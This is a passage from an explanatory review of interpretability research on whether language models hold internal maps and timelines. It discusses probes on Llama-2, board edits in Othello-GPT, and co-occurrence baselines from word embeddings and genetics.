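It is hard to tell from R² how far off a typical dot is, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't give errors in kilometres or years. The closest available figure for distance comes from *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), which repeated the work on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same list of world places. The average error on held-out places was 535 miles (about 860 km), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. This figure probably understates the error a little, because it leaves out about 7,000 places for which the model could not name the right country.

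For dates, one can work out a rough error from R², since

$$\text{typical error} = \text{standard deviation of the true dates} \times \sqrt{1 - R^2},$$

where "typical" means the root of the average squared error. If the release dates in the entertainment set fell evenly across the 70 years, their standard deviation would be about 20 years and the largest model's typical error about 7. The same assumption gives about a year and a half for headlines.

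The estimate is firmer for the historical figures. The set has at most 350 people per decade, so its 37,539 people must occupy at least 107 decades, and the standard deviation of their dates can't be much below 310 years. With an R² of 0.835, the typical error is at least about 125 years. R² is based on squared errors, which give large misses extra weight, so a minority of badly misplaced ancient figures could account for much of that.

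Gurnee and Tegmark preferred a relative measure, because an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. A place's *proximity error* is the share of all predictions that land closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random guessing scores 0.5. The largest model scores 0.071 on the world map, averaged over countries, which means that for a typical place, about 7% of predictions are closer to its true location than its own.

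Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked about the paper, noticed that its main figure puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The probe itself may cause some of these errors. For example, "Boston" could mean the city in Massachusetts, at about 71 degrees west, or the town in England, at about 0 degrees. If both were equally likely given the activations, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error would be halfway between them, in the ocean.

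### Is the geography in the network or in the probe?

Gurnee and Tegmark ran several checks on how much the probe contributed to the picture. In one, they replaced the linear probe with a nonlinear one that had 256 hidden units, in case the network stored locations in a form that weighted sums could not fully recover. The nonlinear probe did hardly any better. On the largest model, it scored 0.926 on world places, against 0.911 for the linear probe, and it did worse on New York and on headlines. The linear probe worked on latitude and longitude without the kind of relabeling that researchers had to do to the squares in Othello before a linear probe worked.

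That result may not hold for every model that learns a map. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models on descriptions of how nearby places relate to each other, and nonlinear probes predicted positions more accurately than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the words before the name. Asking for the latitude and longitude, or adding that the place was in New York, made little or no difference, so the location seems to be available whether or not the text calls for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers expected, and writing the name in capitals had a somewhat smaller effect. For headlines, reading the activations at a full stop after the last word raised the score, perhaps because the network summarizes the sentence there.

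The most serious worry was that the network might hold only country signals, and that the probe learned from its labels where the countries are. The researchers tested this by training new probes, each with one whole country left out of the training set, and did the same with states, boroughs and periods of time. If the network held only country signals, a probe trained without France would not learn to put any weight on the France signal, so it should place French towns near the average position of all the training places.

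The network might also encode the latitudes of cities and of lakes in unrelated ways, with the probe merely adding the two together. To test for this, the researchers held out whole kinds of entity instead. The table gives proximity errors for the largest model. The two columns for the ordinary split differ partly because one averages over regions or periods and the other over kinds of entity.

| Dataset | Ordinary split | Region or period held out | Ordinary split | Kind of entity held out |
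|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For a country left out of the probe's training data, the error more than doubles but stays well below 0.5. The country's dots generally lie in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not at the right spot. This rules out the possibility that the network encodes only which country a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark take the result as weak evidence that the network encodes the relative positions of places, while the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

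They call it weak because the signals might form a hierarchy. The probe can learn from Belgium and Spain how to weight a signal for "western Europe", and that signal would also move its estimates for French towns in the right direction. They suspect something similar themselves, that the network describes each place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods.

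The probe does almost as well on held-out periods of time, but this test is easier because most held-out decades have training examples on both sides. The probe can therefore interpolate from anything that changes gradually over time. On held-out New York boroughs, it performs close to chance, which fits the low spelling-adjusted score.

The probes also transfer fairly well between kinds of entity. The main exception is entertainment, though even there the probe put the works roughly in the right order. Songs, films and books have different spreads of dates in the list, and Gurnee and Tegmark think the probe shifted all the dates of the held-out kind together.

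Their probes still had thousands of weights for each coordinate, so they also trained probes on just the first few principal components, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They scored these probes by R² and by rank correlation, which measures only how well the order of the predictions matches the true order. For example, if three towns lie at latitudes 0, 30 and 60 and the probe predicts 10, 20 and 30, the rank correlation is 1 but R² is only 0.39.

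As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². A small probe could therefore roughly rank places from south to north, but it needed many more weights to predict the degrees accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark see this as further evidence that the network supplies the arrangement and the probe converts it to degrees. But country or continent signals that vary strongly between names might produce the same gap, so the check is better at ruling out memorisation than at ruling out the hierarchy.

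### Space neurons and time neurons

A neuron in these models computes a weighted sum of the activations, applies a simple function to it and adds the result back into the activations along a fixed direction. So a neuron is a little like a probe learned during the network's own training. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes' weights. They found single neurons that respond strongly to where a place is or when something happened, across all the kinds of entities in their lists.

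One neuron in layer 19 of the smallest model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. After rescaling, its activation alone would account for about 59% of the variation in the dates (0.77² ≈ 0.59). The full probe, with 4,096 weights, accounts for 79%.

The neurons help with the worry about labels. The researchers used labels to find them, but the neurons' weights came from next-token prediction alone, not from training on coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark go further and call the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses space and time. A correlation can't establish that by itself, but they also edited some of the neurons and found that changing a time neuron altered the decade the model predicted.

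### The date line and the globe

Marcus reports another objection from Davis in a footnote. The probe treats longitude as a number on a straight scale from −180 to 180 degrees, but longitude is circular, so −180 and 180 are the same line in the Pacific. Fiji, at about 178 degrees, and Samoa, at about −172, are 10 degrees apart on the Earth but 350 apart on the scale.

On a flat world map split at the 180° meridian, a linear probe can place Fiji and Samoa accurately at opposite ends only if the network's activations for them are far apart. If the activations were nearly the same, their weighted sums would be too (unless the weights were enormous), and the probe would misplace at least one of them.

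The straight scale comes from the labels, though, and researchers can choose other labels. A place at latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\theta$ has a position on a globe of radius 1:

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\phi\cos\theta,\; \cos\phi\sin\theta,\; \sin\phi).$$

This puts Fiji, at 18 degrees south, at about (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Samoa, at 14 degrees south, at about (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24), so there is no longer a break at the date line. jacob_drori trained linear probes to predict these three coordinates, and their predictions for held-out places formed a recognisable globe. The average error of 535 miles comes from this experiment and is measured in a straight line through the Earth.

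So the date line doesn't prevent decoding. To yield a globe, the activations must also hold more than just one direction for latitude and one for longitude, because weighted sums of two numbers can only fill a flat sheet. But signals for countries and regions would be enough. A probe could give each country's signal the $x$, $y$ and $z$ of that country's centre and draw a rough globe, just as it could draw a rough flat map. Whether the picture is round or flat depends on the labels.

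In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a preprint about arithmetic in language models, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish four claims that people tend to conflate when a probe is accurate: that a concept is decodable, that the activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to that concept and not to a related one, and that the model's output depends on the shape. The globe plot supports only the first claim. One could test for the shape by checking whether pairs of places on opposite sides of the date line have activations as similar as pairs equally far apart elsewhere.

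### Newer models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a preprint from August 2026, is the broadest repetition so far. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) probed 17 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion weights. The newest series, Qwen3, dates from 2025. The researchers gave each model the phrase "The city of" followed by a name, and fitted ridge probes to the last token's activations.

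Every model yielded a map, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68 for latitude and longitude. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the scores fell to about zero, so the probes weren't succeeding by memorisation. Of the four supposed parallels between language models and brains that they examined, only the map held up consistently in all the models.

These scores are far below the 0.88 to 0.91 of 2023, but they don't show that newer models know less geography, because Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities, which left 36 to train each probe, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had tens of thousands of places. The earlier gain with model size doesn't reappear either. The smallest model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest scored 0.58 and 0.45. With so few cities the scores are noisy, and a small model may know the world's major cities about as well as a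 large one does. The experiment extends the basic finding to more families of models, but it can't show whether their maps have become more accurate. It didn't test dates, so it adds no evidence about timelines.

Researchers have since worked on mapping a single city, which was a weak spot in 2023. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemma families on information about locations in Los Angeles. Nonlinear probes then predicted coordinates with smaller errors from the tuned models than from the untuned ones. Some versions received locations as text and others as continuous numerical codes, and the codes worked as well or better, even though the coordinates never appeared in the text. Extra training can evidently make a city easier to map from a model's activations, but this training supplied the locations directly.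 The result therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn a street-level map from ordinary text, as Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested for New York.

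## Does the model use what the picture shows?

A probe can draw an accurate board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that board to choose its moves. Suppose the later layers of Othello-GPT read only 312 of its 512 activations, and the board could be decoded from the other 200. The picture would be perfect, but erasing those 200 activations wouldn't change any moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* uses a similar split to explain why a decodable world model may have no connection with the output. A probe that takes a weighted sum of hundreds of activations is also flexible enough to pick out a simple fact about the world that the network never needs.

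Some networks carry information that they don't use. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on an Othello network with random weights. After the network's first layer, the probes got 73.3% of squares right, compared with 53% for always answering "empty", because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Yet the network's top prediction was nearly always an illegal move. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, a preprint by Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), reports a similar case in large language models. The models' activations carried error signals that might have explained how models adapt to examples in a prompt, but the models did not use those signals when producing text.

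### Changing one disc

To test whether the model uses the board shown in the picture, researchers change the network's internal board but not the list of moves it receives. In the example below, Black has opened with C5. Asterisks mark White's legal moves on the real board and on a board where D4 has been changed from black to white.

```
      real board       D4 turned white
      3 4 5 6             3 4 5 6
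B     . . . .             . . . *
C     . * B *             . . B *
D     . B B .             . W B *
E     . W B *             . W B *
F     . . . .             . . . *
```

On the edited board, C4 is illegal because it no longer traps anything. The new white disc on D4 makes B6, D6 and F6 legal, since they trap C5, D5 and E5. C6 and E6 stay legal because they rely on the disc on E4.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes the network as first updating its board and then deriving the legal moves from it. If that is right, editing D4 on that board should change the network's predictions from the moves that were legal before the edit to those that are legal after it, even though the input is still "C5". A network that predicts directly from the list of moves played should still predict C4.

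Li and colleagues made such edits as follows:

1. They ran the network on the opening moves of a game and stopped after layer 4.
2. They applied that layer's nonlinear probe to the activations at the last token and computed a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the desired content of the square. If the probe puts white on D4 at 5%, the loss is about 3.0. At 95% it is about 0.05.
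3. They shifted the activations in small steps that reduce the loss, until the probe reported the new disc. This is gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

4. They let the next layer compute its output from the edited activations, then edited that output in the same way. They continued through layer 8 and recorded the network's predictions.

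In the formula, $x$ is the list of activations, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the size of each step. The edit has to be repeated because every layer also reads the activations at earlier tokens, which still reflect the old board. Edits that start before layer 4 are too early, because the activations there don't represent the board reliably. If the edits start near the last layer, the probe shows the new board, but too few layers remain to turn it into moves.

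Li and colleagues scored an edit that leaves $N$ legal moves by taking the network's $N$ most probable moves and counting the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. In the example above, a network that ignored the edit would still have C4 among its top five moves and would make between two and six errors.

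The test covered 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without the edits, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. Since any case with a mistake has at least two errors, the edited network must have got every move right in at least about 94% of the reachable cases and 97% of the unreachable ones.

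The unreachable boards are the harder test because no training game could have led to them. On a reachable board, the edit might only push the network towards a similar position it has seen. The edited board above, with three black discs and two white, is unreachable because Black's first move always flips one white disc, leaving four black and one white. To get the new moves right on such a board, the network has to apply something like the rules of Othello.

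### One added direction

Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single addition. The weights of a linear probe for "D4 is mine" form a direction in the space of activations, so they pushed the activations along it:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{D4, mine}}$$

White is about to move in the example, so making D4 "mine" turns it white. They added the direction at every layer. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which Li and colleagues had not tried.

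| Edit | Source | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Recolour a disc, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Recolour a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Recolour a disc after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
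| Undo a flip made by the latest move | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

For the last row, they subtracted the direction that marks a disc as just flipped. That edit worked less well than the others but still removed about 70% of the errors.

The method also works on networks trained on more than one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and variants with different rules in *MetaOthello*, and edited the networks' internal boards by adding probe directions at all eight layers. Directions from a probe trained on one game changed the board of another game almost as effectively as directions from that game's own probe. They conclude that the network represents the board in one shared form for both games.

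### Maps of what matters for a move

Li and colleagues used their edits to draw another kind of picture, which they call a latent saliency map. They pick a move, edit each square in turn, and colour the square by how far the move's probability falls:

$$S_s = p_0 - p_s$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the move before any edit and $p_s$ its probability after the edit to square $s$. A saliency map shows how much the prediction depends on each square, whereas an ordinary board picture shows what a probe can decode about it.

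In the example, a perfect network would give White's move to C4 a probability of one third. Turning D4 white or E4 black makes C4 illegal, so both squares get a value of 0.33. Recolouring C5, D5 or E5 leaves C4 legal but raises the number of legal moves to four or five, which lowers C4's probability and gives these squares values between 0.08 and 0.13. The map should therefore show two bright squares and three dim ones.

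The published maps for the network trained on synthetic games look much like this. The squares that make the chosen move legal almost always have higher values than the others. The maps for the network trained on championship games are messier. Squares that matter for legality usually have high values, but so do many others. Li and colleagues think this makes sense because expert moves depend on features of the whole board. That is plausible, but the probes for this network were also much less accurate, so poor edits may explain some of the high values on other squares.

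A dim square may still be relevant, because the method edits only one square at a time. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so neither line stands out. If a move traps several discs along a single line, only changing the colour of the disc next to the new one makes the move illegal. Changing a disc further along leaves a shorter line that still traps discs. Li and colleagues point out both effects.

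Hazineh and colleagues drew a similar map using linear edits after layer 6, but recorded changes in a move's raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities. Their map also includes moves that are currently illegal. A move's score rose when an edit would make the move legal and fell when an edit would make it illegal.

### Could the edits work by another route?

Editing activations along a probe's direction may change more than the encoded board. The activations might also contain ready-made signals such as "D6 is legal". On ordinary boards those signals correlate with the contents of nearby squares, so pushing D4 towards white might raise the score of D6 even if no later layer uses the encoded board.

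A change in a network's predicted moves does not by itself show that an edit worked by changing its internal board. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. At layer 5, the researchers added a direction that distinguishes the two games. The network's predictions shifted towards the variant's legal moves, but a probe read the variant's board only about as accurately as before, even on squares where the two boards differ.

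The best reply to this objection is that the new moves match the edited board. A disturbance of the wrong kind might make C4 less likely, but there is no reason it would make the model treat exactly B6, D6 and F6 as legal without changing C6 and E6. The reply is even stronger for the edits by Nanda and colleagues, because they add the same D4 direction in every position, although its correct effect depends on the other squares. Turning D4 white makes D6 legal if D5 is black and D6 is empty, but doesn't affect D6 if D5 is empty. If the direction acted directly on the move scores, it would favour much the same moves in every position. The errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10, so later layers must combine the edited square with the rest of the board.

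An edit can work even if the probe hasn't found the exact direction the network uses. Chawla and colleagues studied another variant, in which trapped discs are removed from the board. The probe directions for this game and for standard Othello had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, or an angle of roughly 48 degrees. Edits made with the standard Othello directions still worked well on the variant's boards.

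The network can also reverse an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but the probe showed the old colour again after layer 6. The network stopped restoring the old colour only when they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from before the edit may survive because each layer adds its output to the existing activations. They also suggest that later layers may compensate for a disturbance.

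The reversal fits the idea that the network keeps its board consistent with the moves it has received, since those moves still imply the old colour. But it also means that the most successful experiments repeatedly impose the new board on the network. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing all eight layers may be excessive, and leave open how much the network compensates when they edit only one.

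Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and edited the activations so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would have produced. They checked whether the model's scores for the following move resembled its scores after the other move was actually played. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. So repeating the edit across layers isn't always necessary, although similarity between scores is a coarser measure than a count of wrong moves.

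Their edits had no effect in the last two layers, even though linear probes read the board almost perfectly there. The board in those layers seems to be left over from earlier computation. This may also be why edits failed in their one-layer network, where the only step after the layer converts activations into move scores and no later layer can use the board.

Late in the game, the network may not always use its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final output step to each layer's activations to see how early the legal moves appear. From about move 30, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only the squares that make the moves legal to be right. A simpler method may be good enough at that stage,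 because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves.

Yet edits after move 30 still worked, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough early guess and refines it using the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls a world model causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines all of it. The edits are good evidence that the board in Othello-GPT is causal, though the late-game results suggest that it isn't causally complete.

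### Places and dates

The evidence of use is much weaker for maps and timelines. Gurnee and Tegmark edited single neurons rather than the coordinates that their probes decode. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. They then fixed the activation of one time neuron at a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book, and they compared the effect with that of nine other neurons from the same layer.

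This shows that the neuron can influence a date, but three works are a small sample. It also does not test the whole timeline. Raising or lowering one neuron's activation might make later or earlier decades more likely in general, even if the model had no consistent order of events.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for Wikipedia passages where the model got worse at predicting the next token. Zeroing one space neuron raised the loss on "Europe" by 1.97 in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its previous value. The other space neuron mattered most for descriptions of climate, especially the codes for tropical climates.

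These passages are the ten worst cases for each neuron, so they don't show its typical effect. Some have little to do with coordinates or dates. For both time neurons, many of the worst predictions were the first words of song and album titles. A neuron that responds to tropical climates or 1990s pop music could produce much of this pattern.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) came closer to the Othello experiments by using gradient descent to change the coordinates that a probe decoded from a city's name in two smaller language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. In one test, they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires inside GPT-Neo. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. The researchers had trained a classifier on the model's last layer to produce these scores, so the test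 did not involve the model's own next-word predictions.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and edited the activations at the city's name after layer 12. When they moved the decoded coordinates closer to the true ones, the model's accuracy rose by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550. When they pushed the coordinates away from the true ones, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

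Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help, while worse ones removed information it needed. But the collapse may have happened because the edits damaged much more than the location. The probe's error can grow without limit, so 80 steps in the wrong direction may push the activations far outside their normal range. Random noise left accuracy unchanged in the classifier test, but the paper reports no such comparison for next-word prediction. A suitable control would compare each edit with random edits of exactly the same size, as the preprint *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does when it edits the language a model writes in.

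Even with that control, a collapse in accuracy would be less informative than a change to a specific answer, because it would show only that the edit removed or damaged something the model needs. The result would resemble the Othello one if GPT-Neo had named Argentina after the edit to Tokyo, and had named the country at the new location for many other displaced cities.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have edited related properties, but not a city's place on the map. The preprint *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) changed where one object lies relative to another. It lists success rates of 100% for "above", "below" and "left" and 79% for "right", but its overall rate of 74.3% can't be the average of those four. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026), also a preprint, adds a direction for a country to a model's inner states while it writes,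 to test whether the text then fits that country. The direction comes from the average difference between sentences about the country and sentences about the West. This edit could work in a model that had a label for each country but no information about where any of them lay.

The gap exists partly because coordinates are harder to edit than discs. A square has only three possible contents, while latitude varies continuously, and Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have mostly edited features with a few distinct values. They propose a method for editing continuous features, which they tested on how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. It is also less clear what a model should output after a city is moved. Othello's rules determine every legal move after a disc changes colour, but no rule determines whether Tokyo should still be the capital of Japan if it moves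 to Argentina.

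## Could word statistics alone draw the same map?

The evidence that language models use a map of places is thin, so the case for such a map rests mostly on the pictures. But psychologists drew similar pictures years before large language models existed, using only records of which words appear near each other in text. If such records can also produce the maps of 2023, those maps are weak evidence that a language model holds anything more than word statistics.

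### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They looked up 50 large American cities in mid-1990s samples from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Because two neighbouring cities may never share a paragraph in samples of that size, the study used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and paragraphs into 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a flat sheet so that similar ones lay close together.

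The layouts matched the real map only roughly, with correlations of 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, where 1 would be a perfect match. On the same measure, the average of 28 Memphis students who marked the cities on an almost blank sheet scored 0.56. However, the students did much better than the newspapers when Louwerse and Zwaan scored latitude and longitude separately.

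Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because both appear next to "TN". To rule this out, Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often two cities appear within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, about the same as for the newspapers. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Benesh recovered a map of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

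These results look poor beside the map that Gurnee and Tegmark drew, but part of the difference comes from the method. A probe is trained on thousands of true locations. Multidimensional scaling uses only the distances between points, so it can't even tell a map from its mirror image, which has the same distances. A fair comparison would train the same kind of probe on static word embeddings.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from Word2Vec, which computes static word embeddings, and from five versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. With linear probes, the average error was 3,447 km for Word2Vec and between 3,077 and 4,498 km for the language models, and only the larger BERT beat Word2Vec. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec had the lowest average error, 2,612 km. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates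 had average errors of 7,000 to 8,000 km, so every model contained some geographic information, but only about enough to find the right continent.

Gurnee and Tegmark cited this result and objected that the models were small. But they didn't run static embeddings on their own lists, so they didn't make the comparison with older models that Ruder asked for.

### Which part of the text matters

A text can reveal where a town is by mentioning it together with its neighbours or by including sentences such as "A is north of B". Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated these two sources of information by inventing both the maps and the texts. They drew three maps of 20 towns each and wrote a statement about the direction or distance between every pair. All statements appeared equally often in half of the texts, while in the other half, those about neighbouring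 towns appeared more often than those about distant ones.

They then ran four standard methods on the texts, including latent semantic analysis and a version of Word2Vec. The methods produced a significant match to the map in 2 of 24 tests when all pairs of places appeared equally often, and in 23 of 24 when neighbours appeared together more often. So the maps came from how often places appeared together, with almost no contribution from the phrases "north of" and "near".

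Avery and colleagues also tried a model that stores every sentence and compares two towns by how each relates to a third. It recovered all the maps, with correlations of at least 0.83, even when every pair of towns appeared equally often. The maps can therefore be recovered from the content of the sentences as well as from how often towns appear together. A language model processes words in order, so it could learn from both, while a static embedding is mostly limited to how often towns appear together.

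### Four towns on a road

The frequencies turn out to be enough for a surprisingly good map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out why. They measure the association between two words $i$ and $j$ by

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

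where $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words appear near each other and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. A pair that appears together exactly as often as chance has an association of 0. A pair that appears together three times as often has an association of (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Word2Vec gives each word a list of numbers. To a good approximation, training adjusts the lists until multiplying two words' lists number by number and adding the products gives the association between the words. One can therefore compute the principal components of the lists directly from a table of associations.

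The main assumption is that the association between two places depends only on the distance between them, wherever on the map the pair lies. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Take four towns, A to D, spaced 10 km apart along a straight road, and suppose that the association halves with every step:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
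| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

This requires only a mild effect. By the formula, neighbouring towns appear together about 1.7 times as often as they would by chance, and A and D about 1.1 times.

The first step is centring, which subtracts the average of the four towns' lists from each. After that, the leading component gives the towns the values (1, 1/2, −1/2, −1). The test for a component is that multiplying the table by its values returns the same values, up to a common factor. Row A gives 1 + 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 1, and row B gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Rows C and D mirror them, so the test succeeds. (Centring doesn't affect this check because the four values add up to zero.)

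These values put the towns in the right order. The towns lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 km, and a linear probe given only this component places them at 1, 8, 22 and 29 km, with an R² of 0.98, even though the table doesn't list any positions.

The next component is (1, −1, −1, 1). It separates the ends of the road from the middle, so the road appears as a U in a plot of the first two components. The last component, (1, −2, 2, −1), changes sign from each town to the next. The three components account for about 52%, 29% and 19% of the spread, so patterns that change more slowly along the road account for more of it.

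Karkada and colleagues prove a general version for evenly spaced points. The components are waves, and if association falls off smoothly with distance, the longest waves come first. For points on a loop, such as the months of the year, the first two components trace a circle. For points on a line, they trace a curved band, and later components add ripples. For points on a map, the long waves run in both directions, and a linear probe can combine them into latitude and longitude.

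Adding components makes both timelines and maps more accurate, but timelines improve faster. In the theory, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and about four times as many for a map.

This weakens one of Gurnee and Tegmark's checks, in which a few principal components were enough to rank places roughly from south to north but not to predict their latitudes accurately. Co-occurrence alone should produce the same pattern, because one slow wave is enough to put the places in order, while accurate latitudes also require the fast waves.

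### States, years and months

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appear together in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. For the 48 contiguous US states, they predicted the components that would result if association depended only on the distance between the states' centres. They compared the predictions with the components of word embeddings computed from Wikipedia, of a text-embedding model, and of the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In all three, the leading components change gradually across the country, and their patterns resemble the predicted ones.

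The researchers judged this resemblance and chose the predicted model's two free parameters by eye. With Gemma they had to skip the first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

Years allow a closer comparison because they are evenly spaced. In Wikipedia, the association between two years falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, and the components of the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that these years don't fit the pattern of the others, and a map made from word counts should show such kinks where the symmetry fails. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the numerical year from the word embeddings for 1900 to 2020. As they added components, the error on the training years shrank at about the predicted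 rate.

Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order because other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

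They expect the same to hold for geography. If many words are associated with particular regions, neighbouring towns don't have to appear near each other in the text for the map to form, and deleting every sentence that mentions two towns might leave it largely intact.

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Similar patterns have been observed in language models, with one known difference. In static embeddings, "May" sits in the wrong place because it is also a verb, and the researchers had to leave it out when computing the components. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months gets rounder from layer to layer.

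### A map of Europe from DNA

The same mathematics can produce maps from data that contain no words. *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography* analysed the DNA of 1,378 people from 37 European populations, nearly the same sample that Novembre and colleagues studied in 2008. When the researchers plotted each person by the first two principal components of the genetic data and rotated the plot to align with geography, it resembled a map of Europe. *Genetic Structure of Europeans* reports a similar picture from more than 270,000 genetic markers, with Finland, Italy and the Baltic region at the corners.

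The calculation uses no coordinates. People from neighbouring regions tend to be genetically more alike, so the patterns that vary most gradually in the data run across the continent. People don't take this to mean that a genome contains a model of Europe. Unlike a genome, though, a language model could use such a pattern to predict text.

### The comparison on the 2023 lists

Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, tested static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's data in the preprint *World Properties without World Models*. He used their world places and historical figures, kept their split into training and test items, and applied the same kind of linear probe.

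The simplest baseline represents a name by the average of its words' static vectors. Across three standard sets of vectors, the probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, so they explained about half of the variation without a network processing the name. But *How High Is 0.6?* got scores of about 0.6 from spelling alone, so these results don't show that the probes rely on the meanings of the words.

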